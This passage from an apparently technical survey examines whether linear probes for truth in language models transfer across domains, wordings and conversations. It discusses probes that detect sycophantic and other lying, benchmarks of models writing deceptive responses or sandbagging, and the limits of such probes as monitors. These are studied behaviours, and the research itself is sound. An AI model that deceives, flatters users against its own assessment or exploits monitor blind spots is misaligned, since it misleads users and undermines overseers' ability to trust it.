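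Correctness adds another difficulty, because it depends on whether two numbers match. As with the exclusive-or of two properties, a linear probe that can read both numbers might still not detect a match unless the model also represents the match. Sun and colleagues predicted whether the model's answer would be correct by comparing the outputs of two probes or by training a small neural network, and most of these methods were over 90% accurate. Detectors trained only on bare additions were still about 85% accurate on the steps of written solutions to word problems, nearly as accurate as detectors trained on those steps. So information about correctness can hold across contexts even when it doesn't lie along one direction.

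Models may also judge an equation before they have calculated the answer. *The Validation Gap* (Bertolazzi, Mondorf and colleagues, 2025) studied four small models on word problems with single-digit additions. The models checked solutions in their middle layers, mainly by comparing the digits of the equation's result with those of the final answer, but the correct sum became readable only in higher layers. When a solution gave the same wrong sum in both places, Qwen-2.5-1.5B judged only about 12% of the test pairs correctly, although it could always complete the equation correctly. Adding a layer-22 activation to layer 1 raised its accuracy by about 81 percentage points. In such a model, a truth probe at a middle layer might detect consistency instead of correctness, and its failure on consistent errors wouldn't show that the model can't do the addition.

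Results for bare questions are harder to classify. *No Answer Needed* (Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues, 2025) took a model's activations at the end of trivia questions and calculated the difference between the mean for questions it went on to answer correctly and the mean for those it got wrong. Across six models, this direction predicted correct answers with AUROCs of 0.78 to 0.86 on simple arithmetic, but only 0.50 to 0.60 on GSM8K, a set of multi-step math word problems. Using more trivia questions to find the direction didn't improve the GSM8K results, and the largest model, with 70 billion parameters, scored 0.50.

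Probes trained on GSM8K itself did reasonably well from the same point in the text, so the activations already contained something that predicted success before the model started writing. The failure therefore can't be explained just by the model not having completed a long solution yet. The GSM8K probes may have picked up on how difficult the problem looked, for example from its length. The trivia direction probably measures something closer to confidence in recalling a fact, since questions that the model answered with "I don't know" scored even lower than those it got wrong. Weak transfer between these two kinds of question, or between the question-answering tasks that *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues, 2025) compares, is therefore only indirect evidence about whether models represent the truth of statements in a single direction.

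## Transfer to unseen domains, wordings and conversations

Some researchers use probes to tell whether a statement the model reads is true, and others to tell whether an answer the model writes is correct. The most negative transfer results are for probes of answer correctness, but probes for the truth of statements can also fail when the wording is unusual or the conversation continues after a lie.

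### The truth of a statement and the correctness of an answer

A false statement such as "The capital of Australia is Sydney" can appear in an experiment because researchers put it in the prompt, or because they asked for the capital and the model gave this answer. The two methods produce very different sets of false statements.

Researchers who write statements usually choose facts that the model can very likely recall and make about half of the statements false, so the labels mostly match what the model represents as true. When the model writes the answers, it usually gives one that it represents as true. Its wrong answers come mainly from questions where it is mistaken or guessing, so right and wrong answers differ much less in how true the model represents them to be.

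Suppose each activation contains b × s, where s is the truth direction and b is +1 if the model represents the claim as true and −1 if it represents it as false. If b always matches the label, the difference of means contains 2s. But if b is +1 for 95% of the model's correct answers and 85% of its wrong ones, b averages 0.9 for correct answers and 0.7 for wrong ones, so the difference of means contains only 0.2s. A correctness probe must then rely mostly on other differences, such as signs of uncertainty, which may well vary from task to task.

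Labels can also differ from the model's assessment when researchers write the statements. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad give the example of a false sentence about the city of Bissau, which may never have appeared in a model's training data. This should be rare for well-known facts.

### Correctness across question-answering tasks

In *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024) tested correctness probes on ten datasets, including trivia, mathematics, film reviews and sentences with ambiguous pronouns. They used free-form answers from four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, and found that probes worked best on the answer itself, such as the word "Hartford" in a long sentence about Connecticut's capital. In Mistral-7b-instruct, probing the answer instead of the last token of the response raised the AUROC from 0.71 to 0.85 on TriviaQA and from 0.74 to 0.92 on mathematics.

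Orgad and colleagues tested each probe on the other datasets, and most of the scores were above 0.5. However, they reported whichever was larger, the AUROC or 1 minus the AUROC, so a probe that ranked answers backwards with an AUROC of 0.3 would score 0.7. They also compared the probes with a simple measure of the model's confidence, the lowest raw score it gave to any token of the answer. The transferred probes rarely did better than this measure, except between tasks that needed similar skills, such as recalling facts. They concluded that models encode truthfulness in several skill-specific ways.

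This comparison shows that a transferred probe often adds little in practice. The comparison is weaker evidence against a shared direction, because a confidence direction could be the same in every task and still carry no more information than the model's output.

Another experiment by Orgad and colleagues suggests that much of the signal is confidence. They sampled 30 answers to each TriviaQA question and trained probes to recognise different patterns of error. The probes had AUROCs of 0.84 to 0.90 for questions that produced many different answers, but only 0.59 to 0.67 for questions where the model kept giving the same wrong answer. Confidence can't be the whole explanation, though, because when they used a correctness probe to choose among the 30 answers, accuracy rose by 30 to 40 points for some types of error, including cases where the model usually answered wrongly.

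Azizian and colleagues examined the directions themselves. They used three datasets on general knowledge (TriviaQA, Natural Questions and SimpleQA), two on mathematics (GSM8K and the simpler SVAMP), one on biology and one on reading comprehension. Another language model judged whether each answer was correct. They trained a logistic regression for each of the seven datasets, mainly on the activation at the end of the answer in the last layer of Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct. Other layers and models gave similar results.

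The general-knowledge probes transferred to each other, but in most other combinations the probe did much worse than one trained on the test dataset. Most pairs of directions had a cosine below 0.5, while the cosine between the TriviaQA and Natural Questions directions was above 0.7. Across pairs, the correlation between the cosine and how well the probe transferred was 0.59, so the cosine accounts for about 35% of the variation in transfer. Ying and colleagues found that a cosine weighted by the covariance of the activations predicts transfer better.

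"Orthogonal" is too strong a word for these results. In a space of 3,584 dimensions, two random directions typically have a cosine of about 0.02, so a cosine of 0.3 or 0.4 is a substantial overlap. The directions are also filters, and two tasks can share a pattern even when their filters differ.

Azizian and colleagues also trained sparse probes, using a penalty that sets most weights to zero. These were about as accurate as the ordinary probes, but for most pairs of tasks, the two probes shared less than 15% of the coordinates they used. Pairs that transferred well shared more than 30%. These overlaps are weaker evidence than they may seem, because if many coordinates carry the same information, the penalty keeps only a few of them, and small differences in the data can change which ones.

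They then tried to find a direction that would work on a new task:

- A probe trained on the other six tasks together did much worse than one trained on the target task.
- They allowed any weighted sum of the other six directions and chose the weights using labels from the target task. This still did worse than the target's own probe.
- They trained a mixture of 16 small neural networks, with another layer choosing which ones to use for each activation. It did no better than a linear probe trained on the same six tasks, even when they chose its settings using the test task.

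The first and third results are evidence that six tasks are too few to find a generally useful correctness direction, though Liu and colleagues recovered more of the loss by training on 41 datasets. The second result doesn't rule out a shared component. In the earlier example, each context's direction was s + d(c), with d(c) twice as long as s and at right angles to the other context-specific parts. The best weighted sum of six such directions has a cosine of only 0.35 with the seventh, even though all seven contain the same s.

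Azizian and colleagues also found that adding the weights of all seven probes worked about as well as training one probe on all the tasks. They take this as evidence that the directions are nearly orthogonal, since overlapping directions would interfere. But directions that overlap positively would reinforce each other, so the result mainly suggests that they don't oppose each other.

Poor transfer also makes it hard to choose a safe cut-off. Azizian and colleagues wanted a probe to accept at most 30% of wrong answers on an unseen task. With the default cut-off, it accepted 34% on average, and at least 69% in the worst fifth of cases. The most cautious method they tried reduced the average to 9%, but the probe then accepted only 24% of correct answers.

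### Which disagreements the distinction explains

The difference between the two targets can explain why these findings seem to contradict Marks and Tegmark, who conclude that larger models represent truth more abstractly, in a way that applies across topics and sentence structures. A model could represent the truth of familiar statements along one direction and still represent uncertainty about mathematics differently from uncertainty about trivia.

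But the distinction doesn't explain the failures on negated statements, where the model only reads the text. The targets also overlap, since the probes Bao and colleagues trained on statements were somewhat useful for filtering a model's own answers.

An intermediate case is a question whose answer the researchers supply. In *Correctness Is a Direction*, Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026) calculated the difference of means between right and wrong answers to 50 multiple-choice questions. For a new question, they chose the answer furthest along this direction. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, when they used a direction from ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, instead of choosing the answer the model gives the highest probability per token.

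| Test questions | Qwen-2.5-1.5B | Gemma-2-2B | Llama-3.2-1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | +24.3 | +20.3 | +6.3 |
| MMLU biology | +20.4 | +19.7 | +5.0 |
| MMLU chemistry | +4.9 | +8.4 | −4.4 |
| MMLU world history | +13.5 | +22.4 | +6.8 |
| TruthfulQA | +4.8 | +12.9 | +8.6 |
| TruthfulQA, with its own direction | +41.5 | +38.1 | +44.9 |
| HellaSwag | −11.0 | −16.7 | −26.7 |

Across five models, the directions from ARC-Challenge, MMLU biology and TruthfulQA had cosines of at most 0.31 with each other. Each direction is a difference of means, so differences between filters can't explain the low cosines. Armstrong and colleagues conclude that models use nearly independent subspaces for different kinds of correctness.

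Some of the low cosines may instead be due to poorly estimated directions. In the small Qwen model, the ARC and biology directions had a cosine below 0.16, yet the ARC direction improved accuracy on biology by 20.4 points, while the direction calculated from biology questions gave no improvement. Armstrong and colleagues note that MMLU provides only 10 to 30 examples per subject for calculating a direction, so the biology direction was probably a poor estimate.

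TruthfulQA is better evidence of a real difference, because the direction found from its own data worked very well. But that direction may partly separate popular misconceptions from less popular answers. HellaSwag provides little evidence about truth, because the task is to choose the most natural continuation of a passage.

The ARC direction also failed when the model wrote the answers itself. Armstrong and colleagues sampled five answers to each TriviaQA question and chose the one furthest along the direction. Accuracy was 35.3%, compared with 36.0% for the model's default answer and 46.7% for choosing a correct answer whenever one was sampled. They blame the format, because the sampled answers were often full sentences while the ARC answers were short phrases. The change from supplied answers to the model's own could also have contributed.

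### Unfamiliar wording

Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, made the statements that the model reads less like ordinary writing. They added typos or stray punctuation, used the word order of Yoda from *Star Wars*, translated the statements into French and Spanish, or negated them. They trained new probes on each altered dataset instead of transferring old ones. A low AUROC therefore means that true and false statements are harder to separate at the chosen layer, not that a direction learned from ordinary text has stopped working.

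The researchers measured how unfamiliar the text was by its perplexity, which is low when the model gives high probabilities to the tokens it reads. For a model with public training data, text with higher perplexity also contained phrases that were rarer in that data.

Probes for Llama 3.1 8B had AUROCs of at least 0.96 on Azaria and Mitchell's unaltered statements. The AUROC fell as typos, punctuation changes and unusual word order raised the text's perplexity. It fell about as fast for MMLU questions that the model had originally answered correctly as for all MMLU questions, so gaps in the model's knowledge can't explain the decline.

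The size of the effect depended on the model. The table shows how steeply the AUROC of a small neural-network probe fell as perplexity rose, with more negative numbers meaning a faster decline.

| Model | Azaria and Mitchell's statements | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | −0.07 | +0.29 |
| Gemma 3 12B | −0.17 | +0.08 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.43 | −1.76 |
| OLMo 2 13B | −0.62 | −1.20 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | −1.53 | −5.30 |

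Haller and colleagues conclude that truth representations depend on superficial resemblance to the training data, regardless of the model. The Gemma results don't fit this conclusion well, although the 12-billion-parameter model did decline on TruthfulQA. The steep slope for the largest Llama model is also hard to interpret, because if a larger model assigns a higher probability to the same damaged text, an equal fall in AUROC will produce a steeper slope.

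Some of the drop in AUROC may be reasonable, because a few typos in a short sentence can make a city's name unrecognisable, so that the model can no longer identify the claim. The drop after translation is harder to explain this way, because perplexity didn't rise, though machine translation can introduce errors of its own. The translation result also shows that unfamiliarity, at least as measured by perplexity, isn't the only cause.

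Negating statements did not raise their perplexity or make true ones harder to separate from false ones. Haller and colleagues therefore attribute the failure that Levinstein and Herrmann found to the trained probe rather than to the model's representation. This agrees with the later work on negation, although, as noted earlier, a probe trained only on negated statements can succeed without detecting their truth.

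These results suggest that the shared component s in the additive model can be shorter for unfamiliar text. If so, even a perfectly estimated truth direction would work less well on badly written text. Balancing the training data or projecting out confounds would not restore the lost signal.

### When the lie comes earlier in a conversation

Ichmoukhamedov and Martens made three short conversation formats that end with the assistant's true or false claim, then extended each one with unrelated small talk. They trained linear probes on the last token's activation in Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Ministral-8B-Instruct, and always tested them on a topic left out of training.

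Probes trained on plain statements transferred well to the short conversations but very poorly to the extended ones. Training on a short conversation instead didn't fix this. Ichmoukhamedov and Martens plotted activations along the two main directions of variation in the short conversations, and the activations from the extended conversations occupied a much smaller region and had a very different shape.

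To fix this, they ended every conversation, in both training and testing, with the same phrase, a request to consider whether the conversation contained a lie. This greatly improved transfer from short to extended conversations in all three formats, but slightly worsened transfer between some short ones. A control request to count letters also helped, but less, so part of the benefit comes from making the endings alike and part from asking about lies.

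The failure seems to depend on where the probe reads the conversation. Small talk can't change activations earlier in the text, so a probe that reads the end of the lie must give the same score in the short and extended versions. The last token after the small talk may carry little information about an earlier claim. Someone looking for lies could therefore apply a probe at the end of every statement instead of adding a phrase. Orgad and colleagues similarly got better results by probing the answer than by probing the end of the response. But this wouldn't help if only later text reveals that a claim was false.

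### Statements that are neither true nor false

A probe trained on true and false statements scores any text, including a claim about a place that doesn't exist. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad therefore added a third class, "neither", for statements with invented names, such as "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate." They wrote statements about city locations, medical treatments and word definitions, and tested 16 models with about 3 to 14 billion parameters.

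They allowed the two-class probes to answer "neither" when uncertain, but these probes still confidently classified many of the invented statements as true or false. Nothing in the training data had required such statements to score near the boundary. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad's alternative probe learns from every token of a statement:

1. Train a linear classifier to separate true statements from all the others, assuming that at least one token in each true statement carries the signal.
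2. Mark the highest-scoring tokens in the true statements as positive, but only in the part that completes the claim, such as "Latvia" in "The city of Riga is in Latvia."
3. Train a new linear classifier on these individual tokens.
4. Do the same for false statements and for "neither", then convert the three scores into probabilities.

This probe transferred better between the three subjects than the two-class probes or a three-class probe that used only the last token. But the two-class probes had no invented statements in their training data, so the comparison with them doesn't show how much of the gain comes from the new procedure.

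The directions for "true" and "false" were not exact opposites. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad infer that truth and falsehood don't lie along a single axis, but the same result can occur when they do. Suppose true statements are at (1, 0), false ones at (−1, 0) and invented ones at (0, −3), where the first coordinate is truth and the second is familiarity. Subtracting the average of the other two classes from the true statements gives (1.5, 1.5), and doing the same for the false statements gives (−1.5, 1.5). These directions are at right angles, even though true and false statements differ only along the first coordinate.

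The choice of what counts as "not true" can therefore change the direction. In *Representational Stability of Truth in Large Language Models*, Dies, Maynard and colleagues (2025) measured this effect. They first trained the same kind of probe to separate true statements from everything else, including false statements, invented ones, claims from fiction (such as Bikini Bottom being in the Pacific Ocean) and random activations. They then moved one group into the "true" class and retrained the probe on the same activations. The table shows how many true statements the original probe recognised, and how many changed label after each move.

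| Subject | Recognised at first | Changed: invented moved | Changed: fictional moved | Changed: random moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| City locations | 94% | 4.8% | 1.1% | 2.8% |
| Medical treatments | 77% | 12.2% | 1.3% | 4.2% |
| Word definitions | 70% | 40.6% | 8.2% | 7.3% |

Reclassifying the invented statements also rotated the direction most, and for word definitions the rotation was in some cases almost 90 degrees. Dies and colleagues found that activations for fictional statements were far from those for true statements, while those for invented statements were much closer. Reclassifying a distant group may require only a small weight on the direction that separates it, while a nearby group requires a larger weight and therefore a larger rotation.

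Dies and colleagues attribute the instability to weaknesses in how models represent truth, because the activations never changed. But the original probe was also least accurate on word definitions, which leaves more statements close to the boundary. In addition, there were about 3,500 invented word definitions and only 2,500 true ones, so moving the invented ones into the "true" class made them the majority of it. Class sizes can't be the whole explanation, since medical treatments had fewer invented statements than cities but more changed labels. Still, a large rotation is partly to be expected when the probe's task changes from recognising true statements to recognising a class made up mostly of invented ones.

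## Shared and domain-specific truth directions in the same model

In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying and colleagues propose that a model has truth directions ranging from ones that work in all domains to ones that work in only one. If so, a probe that fails in a new domain may have missed a general direction that the model does have. The model may also have domain-specific directions even when a probe works in the new domain.

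### Five types of truth and two types of lying

The first datasets cover five types of truth.

| Type | True | False |
|---|---|---|
| Definitional | A triangle has three sides. | A triangle has four sides. |
| Empirical | Humans have 23 pairs of chromosomes. | Humans have 24 pairs of chromosomes. |
| Logical | 99 < 100 | 99 < 90 |
| Fictional | Peter Pan can fly. | Peter Pan cannot fly. |
| Ethical | Telling a jury the correct information: "This is not wrong." | The same action: "This is wrong." |

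The language model Gemini 3 Pro wrote about 1,200 claims for each of the first four types, half of them true. It wrote the true claims first, then a false version of each, and Ying and colleagues removed poor or ambiguous ones by hand. The 4,000 ethical examples use short descriptions of actions from an existing dataset.

For sycophantic lying, Ying and colleagues constructed pairs of examples from the model's own answers:

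1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question about science, medicine or mathematics and record its answer.
2. Ask again, adding a biography of the user as an expert (such as a physics professor at Stanford) and the answer that the user believes.
3. If the model switches to the user's answer, count this as a lie.
4. Pair it with an honest example that has the same question and biography, but in which the user states the model's original answer and the model gives it again.

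The model agrees with the user in both examples, so a probe can't tell them apart just by detecting agreement. However, a model that switches its answer isn't necessarily lying. If a physics professor gives a different answer, the model may change its assessment and would then represent the new answer as true. Ying and colleagues therefore kept only cases where the model was fairly confident in its original answer or, in another version, where that answer was correct. Both versions gave similar results. But the main model switched only 8.5% of the time, and more often when it was less confident, so some of the switches may still have reflected real changes in its assessment.

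The "expectation-inverted" dataset puts Azaria and Mitchell's statements after the instruction "Pretend you're a dishonest person making statements about the world." The user therefore expects false statements, so the dataset labels false statements as honest and true ones as lies. Ying and colleagues also used three existing benchmarks, on role-playing, insider trading and sandbagging, in which the model writes its own deceptive responses.

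The main results come from layer 33 of Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct showed a similar pattern.

### Where the probes transfer

| Training data | Test data | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Any one domain | New examples from the same domain | Above 0.95 |
| Definitional truth | Empirical truth | 0.99 |
| The truth types | Sycophantic and expectation-inverted lying | About 0.55 |
| Sycophantic lying | Definitional truth | 0.60 |
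| Expectation-inverted lying | The truth types | About 0.28 |
| All domains together | Each domain | About as high as the best single-domain probe |

Probes trained on one of the five truth types transferred well to the others and to some of the three benchmarks. Probes from earlier papers failed to detect sycophantic and expectation-inverted lying.

The AUROC of 0.28 is evidence that literal truth partly transferred. The labels in the expectation-inverted dataset are the opposite of literal truth, so a probe that learned only literal truth from them would rank ordinary facts backwards, giving an AUROC near 0.

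The 0.55 in the other direction has a similar explanation. Most of the truth-type claims answer the request "Please tell me a fact", so a true claim is also what the user asked for. As in Jayabahu's trials with allies, a probe could fit the labels by learning either property. In the expectation-inverted data, true claims are never what the user asked for and false claims always are, so a probe that responded equally to both properties would score at chance.

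The joint probe ranks true claims above false ones when the user asks for a fact, but false ones above true ones when the user asks for dishonesty, so it can't be measuring literal truth either. It is closer to a probe for honesty in context, or for doing what the user expects. Its label on these two kinds of data is the exclusive-or of whether the claim is true and whether the user asked for dishonesty. As with negation, this exclusive-or requires its own direction.

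### A cosine weighted by the covariance

Ying and colleagues asked whether the geometry of the probes explains these results. The cosine between two probes treats every dimension of the activations equally, but a probe's weight on a dimension matters only if the activations vary along it.

Let a and b be the weights of two probes, and let Σ_total be the covariance matrix of the test activations, with both classes together. The probes give an activation h the scores a·h and b·h. Over the test data, these scores have variances aᵀΣ_total a and bᵀΣ_total b, and their covariance is aᵀΣ_total b. Dividing the covariance by the two standard deviations gives:

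aᵀΣ_total b / √(aᵀΣ_total a × bᵀΣ_total b)

Ying and colleagues call this the Mahalanobis cosine similarity, and it is the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data. It equals the plain cosine if all dimensions vary equally and independently.

Language model activations are far from this. In these datasets, most of the variation lies along fewer than 200 directions in a space of 8,192 dimensions. Suppose two probes share a part of length 1 in the dimensions that vary, and each also has its own part of length 3 in the dimensions that hardly vary. If those two longer parts are at right angles to each other, the plain cosine between the probes is 1/(1 + 9) = 0.1, although they give almost identical scores.

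The plain cosine can also make two probes look more alike than they are. For example, the probes (1, 0) and (1, 1) have a plain cosine of 0.71 on any test set. In both test sets below, true and false statements differ on average only in the first coordinate, and the noise in the two coordinates is independent, so (1, 0) is the best possible probe. The AUROCs assume normally distributed scores.

| | First test set | Second test set |
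|---|---|---|
| Gap between the class averages | 16 | 2 |
| Variance within each class, first coordinate | 36 | 1 |
| Variance within each class, second coordinate | 1 | 100 |
| Plain cosine | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Weighted cosine | 0.995 | 0.14 |
| AUROC of (1, 0) | 0.97 | 0.92 |
| AUROC of (1, 1) | 0.97 | 0.56 |

The extra weight on the second coordinate is harmless in the first test set because that coordinate barely varies there, but the weight adds a lot of noise to the score in the second test set.

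For each pair of datasets, Ying and colleagues trained a probe on one, tested it on the other, and compared its AUROC with the plain and weighted cosines between the two datasets' probes. A linear fit on the weighted cosine explained 98% of the variation in AUROC, compared with 56% for the plain cosine. They argue that the moderate correlation Azizian and colleagues found between cosine and transfer reflects a limitation of the plain cosine.

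### Why the relationship is almost a straight line

Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte (2026) explain the close fit in *Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity*. Let s be the transferred probe's separation on the test data (the gap between the classes' average scores, in within-class standard deviations). Let z be the separation of the best possible probe, the linear discriminant w = Σ⁻¹Δ. With equal numbers of true and false statements, Σ_total is Σ + ¼ΔΔᵀ. If we scale the transferred probe a so that its scores have a variance of 1 within each class, then a·Δ = s, and the three parts of the weighted cosine are:

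aᵀΣ_total w = s(1 + z²/4)

aᵀΣ_total a = 1 + s²/4

wᵀΣ_total w = z²(1 + z²/4)

The weighted cosine is therefore:

(s/z) × √((1 + z²/4)/(1 + s²/4))

This approaches s/√(4 + s²) as z grows. If the scores are normally distributed, the AUROC also depends only on s and equals Φ(s/√2), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Both are S-shaped functions of s, similar enough that plotting the AUROC against the limit s/√(4 + s²) gives almost a straight line. Its slope at s = 0 is 1/√π, or about 0.564.

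| Separation s | Weighted cosine, large z | AUROC | Straight line with slope 0.564 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.45 | 0.76 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 0.71 | 0.92 | 0.90 |
| 3 | 0.83 | 0.98 | 0.97 |

So the fit comes mostly from statistics, not from anything specific to truth. The follow-up paper also found this fit for probes that classify gender, topic and sentiment. R² was at least 0.93 in all eight combinations of model, layer and subject, while R² for the plain cosine fell as low as 0.06. Using only the variance of each coordinate and ignoring the covariances reduced R² for the main truth data from 0.98 to 0.44.

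The weighted cosine also doesn't help predict whether a probe will transfer to a new domain, because calculating it requires a probe trained on labelled data from that domain, and anyone with those labels can measure the AUROC directly. It is more useful for correcting the argument that a low plain cosine means two domains have separate truth directions. The weighted cosine works less well for the difference of means, where R² was 0.79, because the derivation assumes that the reference probe is close to the linear discriminant.

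### Extracting general and specific directions

Ying and colleagues used nullspace projection, which repeatedly trains a probe and removes its direction, to look for directions at both ends of the spectrum. Their two-stage version, called Stratified INLP, works as follows:

1. Train a probe on all the domains together and record its direction.
2. Project this direction out of the activations and train another joint probe. Repeat to get several general directions, all at right angles to each other.
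3. Project out all the general directions.
4. Use only one domain's data to train a probe on what remains, and repeat to get several directions for that domain. Do the same for every other domain.

The first general direction's accuracy ranged from 85% on logical claims to 100% on insider trading. The next four directions also had high accuracy across the domains.

Some subsets of domains still shared directions after this, so Ying and colleagues added rounds between the two stages. The main text describes 14 directions (5 from all domains, 3 from the truth types, and 6 from definitional, empirical and fictional truth), but the appendix lists 22 in one place and 21 in another. In each account, they then extracted four directions per domain. Most of these were accurate in their own domain but close to chance in the others.

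The last result is partly a product of the procedure, because the earlier rounds removed directions that worked in several domains. But that removal does not explain why accurate directions remained. They show that each domain has its own information about the label, which an ordinary probe trained on that domain can combine with the shared information.

### Directions shared by only some domains

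In another experiment, Ying and colleagues looked for directions between the two extremes. They used LEACE, which makes the average activations of two classes equal, to erase one truth type at a time. They then trained a new probe on each domain's changed activations and tested it on all the domains.

Accuracy on the erased type fell to chance, while probes for the other domains still worked almost perfectly on their own data. But depending on which type was erased, a probe could still work well on some of the other domains and fail completely on others. Suppose definitional, empirical and fictional truth share one direction, while definitional and ethical truth share another. Erasing empirical truth would remove the first direction, so a definitional probe would stop working on fictional claims but still work on ethical ones.

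The simplest version of the additive model doesn't predict these uneven losses. Suppose each type's truth direction is s + d(c), where all the parts have length 1 and are at right angles. Any two types then have a cosine of 0.5. Projecting out one type's direction lowers the cosine between any two of the others to 0.33, so every pair loses the same amount. Directions shared by subsets of the domains could explain uneven losses, but context-specific parts of different lengths could also cause some of the unevenness, so the experiment isn't conclusive by itself.

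Ying and colleagues also fitted a model to all the transfer and erasure results. It gives each possible group of domains its own subspace, which only those domains share. In this model, a probe's AUROC above chance in another domain is the sum of its weights on the subspaces both domains share, and erasing a domain removes every subspace whose group includes it. A penalty keeps the number of subspaces small. The largest subspaces belonged to groups of three to six domains, such as ethical, definitional and logical truth. Neither the subspace for all domains nor the subspaces for single domains received most of the capacity.

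This supports the view that there are several partly shared truth directions rather than a single one. But the weights can't be negative, so the model can't represent results below chance, such as the 0.28. It also assumes that contributions to AUROC add up, although AUROC levels off near 1.

### Sycophancy before and after post-training

Post-training turns a base model, which has learned only to predict text, into a chat model. Ying and colleagues compared the base and chat versions of several Llama and Qwen models. Probes trained on the truth types had an AUROC of 0.74 on sycophantic lying in both the 70- and 8-billion-parameter Llama base models, but 0.62 and 0.59 in the corresponding chat models. The two Qwen pairs showed a similar drop only with a stronger penalty on the probe's weights.

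Post-training seems to change truth directions for plain facts much less. In *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, Du, Li and colleagues (2025) calculated difference-of-means directions for factual statements in Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. The directions were very similar before and after post-training, and interventions using a direction from the base model also worked in the post-trained model. Post-training may therefore affect how sycophantic answers relate to truth without changing how the model represents simple facts.

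Ying and colleagues suggest that the change could help explain why chat models are more sycophantic than base models. But sycophantic behaviour can change a lot with almost no change in transfer. In *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway*, training Mistral-7B to disagree with mistaken users reduced its sycophancy from 28% to 2%, while the AUROC of a sycophancy probe on true and false statements went from 0.844 to 0.836.

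The same paper attributes its much better transfer to the difference of means, but its appendix undermines this explanation. In three models, the probes that reached AUROCs of 0.83 to 0.85 were logistic regressions on full activations, like those of Ying and colleagues but with a stronger penalty.

The two papers also define sycophancy differently. *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* reads the end of a prompt in which the user states a right or wrong answer, before the model has replied. Its probe therefore detects whether the user is mistaken, which is close to an ordinary question of truth. Ying and colleagues read the model's reply and test whether it contradicts an earlier answer. A model could represent the user's error as it represents other false statements, but represent its own agreement differently.

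### Does joint training reveal a shared direction?

Ying and colleagues infer from the joint probe that general truth directions exist even where transfer between individual domains fails. This inference has three problems: nullspace projection can find many directions for one feature, a language model wrote much of the data, and a joint direction may just be a sum of domain-specific ones.

Finding several accurate directions at right angles to each other doesn't imply that the model has that many truth features. In the earlier example with correlated noise, nullspace projection needed two rounds even though the class averages differed along only one direction. *Iterative Erasure Count Is Not an Affine-Invariant Concept Dimension* (2026) proves that the number of directions found this way depends on the coordinates used for the activations, so rescaling the same data can change the count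 without changing the information in it.

Ying and colleagues acknowledge that nullspace projection isn't an ideal method for erasing a concept. They chose it because it finds several orthogonal directions with high accuracy. They count a direction as a truth direction if truth can be read from it, whether or not the model uses it, so all five general directions qualify. The result supports the claim that directions with different degrees of generality exist, but the number of directions found is only weak evidence of how the model organises truth.

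The model-written data raise a different problem, because Gemini's false claims may share a style. Gemini's instructions list adding "not" or "no" as one way to make a claim false, so these words are a likely cue. If a quarter of the false claims contained "not" and none of the true ones did, a classifier based only on that word would have an AUROC of 0.625 on all the types Gemini wrote. This is far below the 0.99 between definitional and empirical truth, but a probe could combine several such cues.

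Ying and colleagues list this as a limitation and say they varied the kinds of negation to reduce it. They also plotted the activations along the directions of greatest variation and found true and false claims mixed together, which rules out only the most obvious cues. The ethical examples are better evidence, because probes transferred well between them and the other types even though Gemini didn't write them and their labels depend on a verdict about an action.

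Another check would be to train a classifier on the words alone, as Garg did for Marks and Tegmark's statements, and test it on the other truth types. Garg proposes treating this classifier's score as a floor and measuring how much of the range between it and the best achievable score a probe recovers. For example, if the words alone gave an AUROC of 0.80 and a perfect score were possible, a probe with 0.99 would recover 95% of the range.

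The most serious difficulty is that a sum of unrelated directions can separate true from false statements in every domain whose direction it includes. Suppose ten domains each have their own truth direction, all at right angles, and true and false statements in each domain are 10 standard deviations apart along that domain's direction. The sum picks up noise from all ten directions, so the separation in each domain falls to 10/√10 ≈ 3.2 standard deviations, which still gives an AUROC of 0.99.

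Sycophancy directions may also be shared across domains or specific to one. *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) trained separate probes for agreeing with a user about facts and about opinions. Applying each probe to the other kind of agreement reduced the AUROC by 0.06 to 0.07 in a Gemma model, but by 0.22 to 0.30 in a Llama model. A probe trained on both kinds matched or slightly exceeded the separate probes in both models, even though the two kinds appeared to share less in Llama.

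Ying and colleagues suggest that their general direction may be a superposition of domain-specific directions, which could explain why steering with it failed to make answers more truthful. They still consider such a direction useful for monitoring and recommend training on the most varied data possible, but warn that new kinds of deception may escape detection.

The evidence for a shared component is therefore much stronger for the five truth types than for the two kinds of lying. A probe trained only on definitional claims can't have combined separate directions for each type, so its success on empirical claims must come from something the two datasets have in common. For sycophantic lying, the main evidence is a joint probe whose training data included sycophantic examples, so it could have combined separate directions. A better test would be to train a probe on every other domain and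 check whether it detects sycophantic lying.

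## Whether a direction that classifies across contexts also changes behaviour across them

A truth direction calculated from sentences about cities may also classify Spanish translations correctly, but adding it to a model's activations may not make the model treat a false translation as true. A direction has causal generality if adding it has the intended effect in contexts other than those used to find it.

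### Why accuracy is not enough

A probe can use any information in an activation, but steering affects the output only through the parts that later layers use. Suppose true statements have activations at (1, 1) and false ones at (−1, −1), and later layers use only the first coordinate. The probe (0, 1) classifies every statement correctly, yet adding (0, 1) to an activation has no effect on the output. If this holds in every context, the probe classifies correctly across contexts even though adding its direction never changes the model's behaviour.

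Several experiments have found gaps between how well a direction classifies and how well it changes behaviour. Jayabahu's probe fitted on both allies and rivals classified the flag's true value perfectly, but in two settings, small steps along its direction did not change how often the model told rivals the truth. *Detection Without Correction* (2026) reports that steering along directions that detect hallucinations corrected 0% of them, in models of several sizes and architectures. In *Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (2026), two directions each separated real from fake examples almost perfectly, but they were nearly orthogonal to each other (cosine 0.11) and to the direction used for intervention (0.12 and −0.06).

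### Controls for a steering test

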